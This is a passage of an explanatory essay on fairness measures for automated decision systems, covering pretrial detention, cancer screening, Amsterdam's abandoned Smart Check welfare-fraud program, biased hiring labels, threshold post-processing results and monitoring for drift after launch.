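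### Pretrial detention and cancer screening

In pretrial detention, the hardest question is whether to use a classifier at all, because arrests are a poor measure of crime and the state would be jailing people for crimes they have not committed. If a court uses a score, statistical parity is a poor criterion because, as Carey and Wu explain, it allows false negatives to be traded for false positives as if the two were equally bad.

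Equal false positive rates are not enough either, because a court could have matched the rates in ProPublica's data by wrongly labeling about 320 more white defendants as higher risk. A ceiling on every group's false positive rate rules that out. If the law forbids separate cut-offs by race, the court can meet the ceiling by raising the cut-off for everyone, which means detaining fewer people. The court would also need the scores to be calibrated within each racial group, since judges read them.

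In cancer screening, by contrast, a hospital can improve one group's results without taking anything from another. Suppose a program finds 80 of 100 cancers in one group and 60 of 100 in another. The hospital can lower the second group's cut-off until the program finds 80 there too. If each extra cancer takes 50 more scans to find, the hospital needs 1,000 more scans to find the extra 20, and it can judge whether that is worthwhile.

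The cause of the gap also matters less here than in lending. A patient needs treatment whether the program missed the cancer because of past injustice or because the disease looks different in that group. Knowing the cause still helps the hospital choose a remedy, such as better images or more training data.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam chose its fairness measure in advance and still abandoned its program, Smart Check, which was meant to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank records and visit homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The program used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, and left out sex, nationality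 and age.

City officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They therefore chose to equalize the "false positive share", which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and test results from the city, compared this with other measures for the original version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
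|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures the program was harder on non-Dutch applicants, and by the last it was harder on Dutch ones. The city's measure can also hide a difference in how often blameless applicants are flagged. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one, because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants were blameless. This matters less when few applications have problems,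 because then nearly everyone is blameless and the two measures are almost equal.

The city reweighted its training data to narrow the gap. Problem applications from people with non-Western nationalities counted for less, and sound ones counted for more. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. But Lighthouse found side effects. The gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

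In 2023, the city ran the program on nearly 1,600 live applications, and its errors now affected different groups. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be than non-Dutch ones. The alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot that November.

Accounts of the results conflict. Lighthouse reports that investigations increased and that the program was barely better than caseworkers at finding problem applications. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the program appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both claims about performance are weaker because, according to Lighthouse, Smart Check had fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

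The bias results may fairly be called "inconclusive." Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the program wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, urged the city to stop. It argued that using an algorithm on applicants' personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city who opposed the project, suggested building a program to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. These were among the strongest objections, and they addressed the first question on the list rather than error rates. By then, the city had moved on to the later questions.

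Choosing a measure in advance gave the city a test that its program could fail, but the city did not hold its caseworkers to the same test. When the pilot ended, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back was also a decision. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the program as out of use but still lists more equal treatment as one of its advantages.

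### Asking the people affected

Officials can't easily guess what the people affected will object to. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of AI in welfare decisions. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted the AI, even when the researchers rewarded accurate answers. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not overcome recipients' basic opposition.

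This is also a reason to be cautious about claims that a criterion matches common sense. Carey and Wu repeat a remark by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan that independence, the family of criteria that includes statistical parity, fits how people reason about fairness. That remark is a judgment by researchers, not a survey result. Even if a survey confirmed it, researchers would need to report the views of people at risk of refusal or investigation separately, since everyone else may outnumber them.

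### Wrong and missing outcomes

Every error rate depends on a record of true outcomes, but hiring records often show only whom the employer chose. Suppose 50 of 100 younger applicants and 50 of 100 older ones are qualified. The employer calls back all 50 qualified younger applicants but only 30 of the qualified older ones. To balance the data, a designer keeps the 30 older applicants who were called back and a random 30 of the 70 who were rejected. Both groups now have a recorded callback rate of 50%. But about 9 of those 30 rejected applicants are qualified, so a program that reproduced the records perfectly would pass every test while rejecting 9 of 39 qualified older applicants.

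In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Sariola and colleagues found this kind of hidden gap in data from a large study of age discrimination in hiring. Making the base rates equal produced classifiers that looked unbiased by the usual measures, but an absolute disparity of 10% remained once the researchers corrected the biased labels in the test data. In some conditions, the measured discrimination changed direction. They could make this correction because the data came from an experiment designed to isolate discrimination, unlike an ordinary employer's records.

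Lenders can't calculate either error rate without knowing whether the people they refused would have repaid. They can learn more by approving a random selection of applicants they would otherwise refuse. For the invented lender, lending to 50 people in each group who scored 0.5 would cost about 100 and let it estimate each group's repayment rate at that score to within about 14 percentage points. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about 385 loans in each group, but the lender has only 250 such applicants.

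Amsterdam's training data had a similar gap, because they covered only people the city had already investigated. More than half of those cases were labeled as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. Lighthouse was therefore not surprised that the program was poorly calibrated and flagged too many people. A higher cut-off could have fixed that, but it would not have explained why the bias changed direction.

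### Small groups in eight evaluations

Separate cut-offs for each group, chosen on old data, don't always narrow the gap between groups when applied to new people. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a tool that sets such cut-offs, in eight evaluations on seven independent datasets from areas including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. When set to statistical parity, the tool narrowed the selection gap in 9 of the 14 cases that began with a gap above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases that began below 5 points.

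Most of the failures with large gaps came from how the gap was measured. Narla compared the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates, whatever their size, and the COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. A single person's result could therefore determine the gap for the whole dataset. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. The last failure disappeared when Narla chose the cut-offs using records that the model had not been trained on.

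Leaving small groups out makes the result steadier, but then nobody checks how the program treats those eight defendants. An auditor could pool several years of records or report the small groups separately with their margins of error.

There is little evidence that the tool does harm when gaps are small. All four cases come from two lending datasets, where the groups are income bands and types of business, not races or sexes. One of the three "worse" results was a change from 1.8 to 1.9 points, and the largest was from 0.9 to 3.1. These results support little more than measuring the gap before trying to correct it.

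A result from one of those datasets, Lending Club, is more worrying. One model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the adjustment, the ratio was close to 1, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from under 4% overall, although only 20% defaulted. Part of the increase came from a change in what the tool maximized rather than from the fairness rule. An auditor who looked only at the ratio would have recorded a success, even though a lender that acted on the predictions would have refused far more people at every income level.

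### What final rates can hide

Equal rates at the end of a process can also hide unequal treatment at earlier stages. Suppose an employer's first round passes 50% of men and 40% of women, and its second passes 40% of the remaining men and 50% of the remaining women. The employer hires 20% of each group, yet it may be treating women unfairly in the first round and men unfairly in the second. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) therefore audited seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, including the decisions made by people. The agency lacked key information about how its supplier's software matched candidates to jobs, so it could not fully check that part of the process on its own.

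The same cancelling can happen inside a model, where one item in the files of a group's members might raise their scores and another lower them. Ferrara describes a test for this, in which a second program predicts each person's group from how much each item contributed to their score. The model fails if the predictions are better than chance. The test is strict enough that it would fail the invented lender, whose groups have different scores under the same rule, so a failure is a reason to examine the items but doesn't prove discrimination.

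### Changes after launch

A classifier that passes its tests at launch can become unfair later, when the economy or the mix of applicants changes. Suppose a recession hits the employers of people in B, and the chance of repayment for those scored 0.9 falls to 70%. The lender now loses 0.2 on average on each of these loans, and a score of 0.9 no longer means the same thing in both groups. But the lender still approves 50% of A and 25% of B, so anyone monitoring only selection rates would miss the change. Repayment records would reveal it, though they can take months or years to arrive.

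Narla recommends monitoring gaps in selection rates with a running total. Each period, the monitor adds the excess of the gap over 11 percentage points, and it raises an alarm once the total passes 10. With monthly checks, a steady gap of 14 points adds 3 each month, so the alarm comes in the fourth month. In a simulation with 21 adjusted models, the monitor quickly flagged nine whose gaps had never fallen below 10 points. It flagged five others seven or eight steps into an artificial shift. The simulation shows that the alarm works as designed, but it doesn't show how often real programs drift.

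Monitoring can find discrimination only after it has begun. Hilde Weerts makes this point in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026) and argues for addressing the deeper causes instead of optimizing afterward. Because of this limit, a lender that still chooses to use a classifier has reason to start with a small number of loans, review refusals by hand, and decide before launch which results would end the trial.
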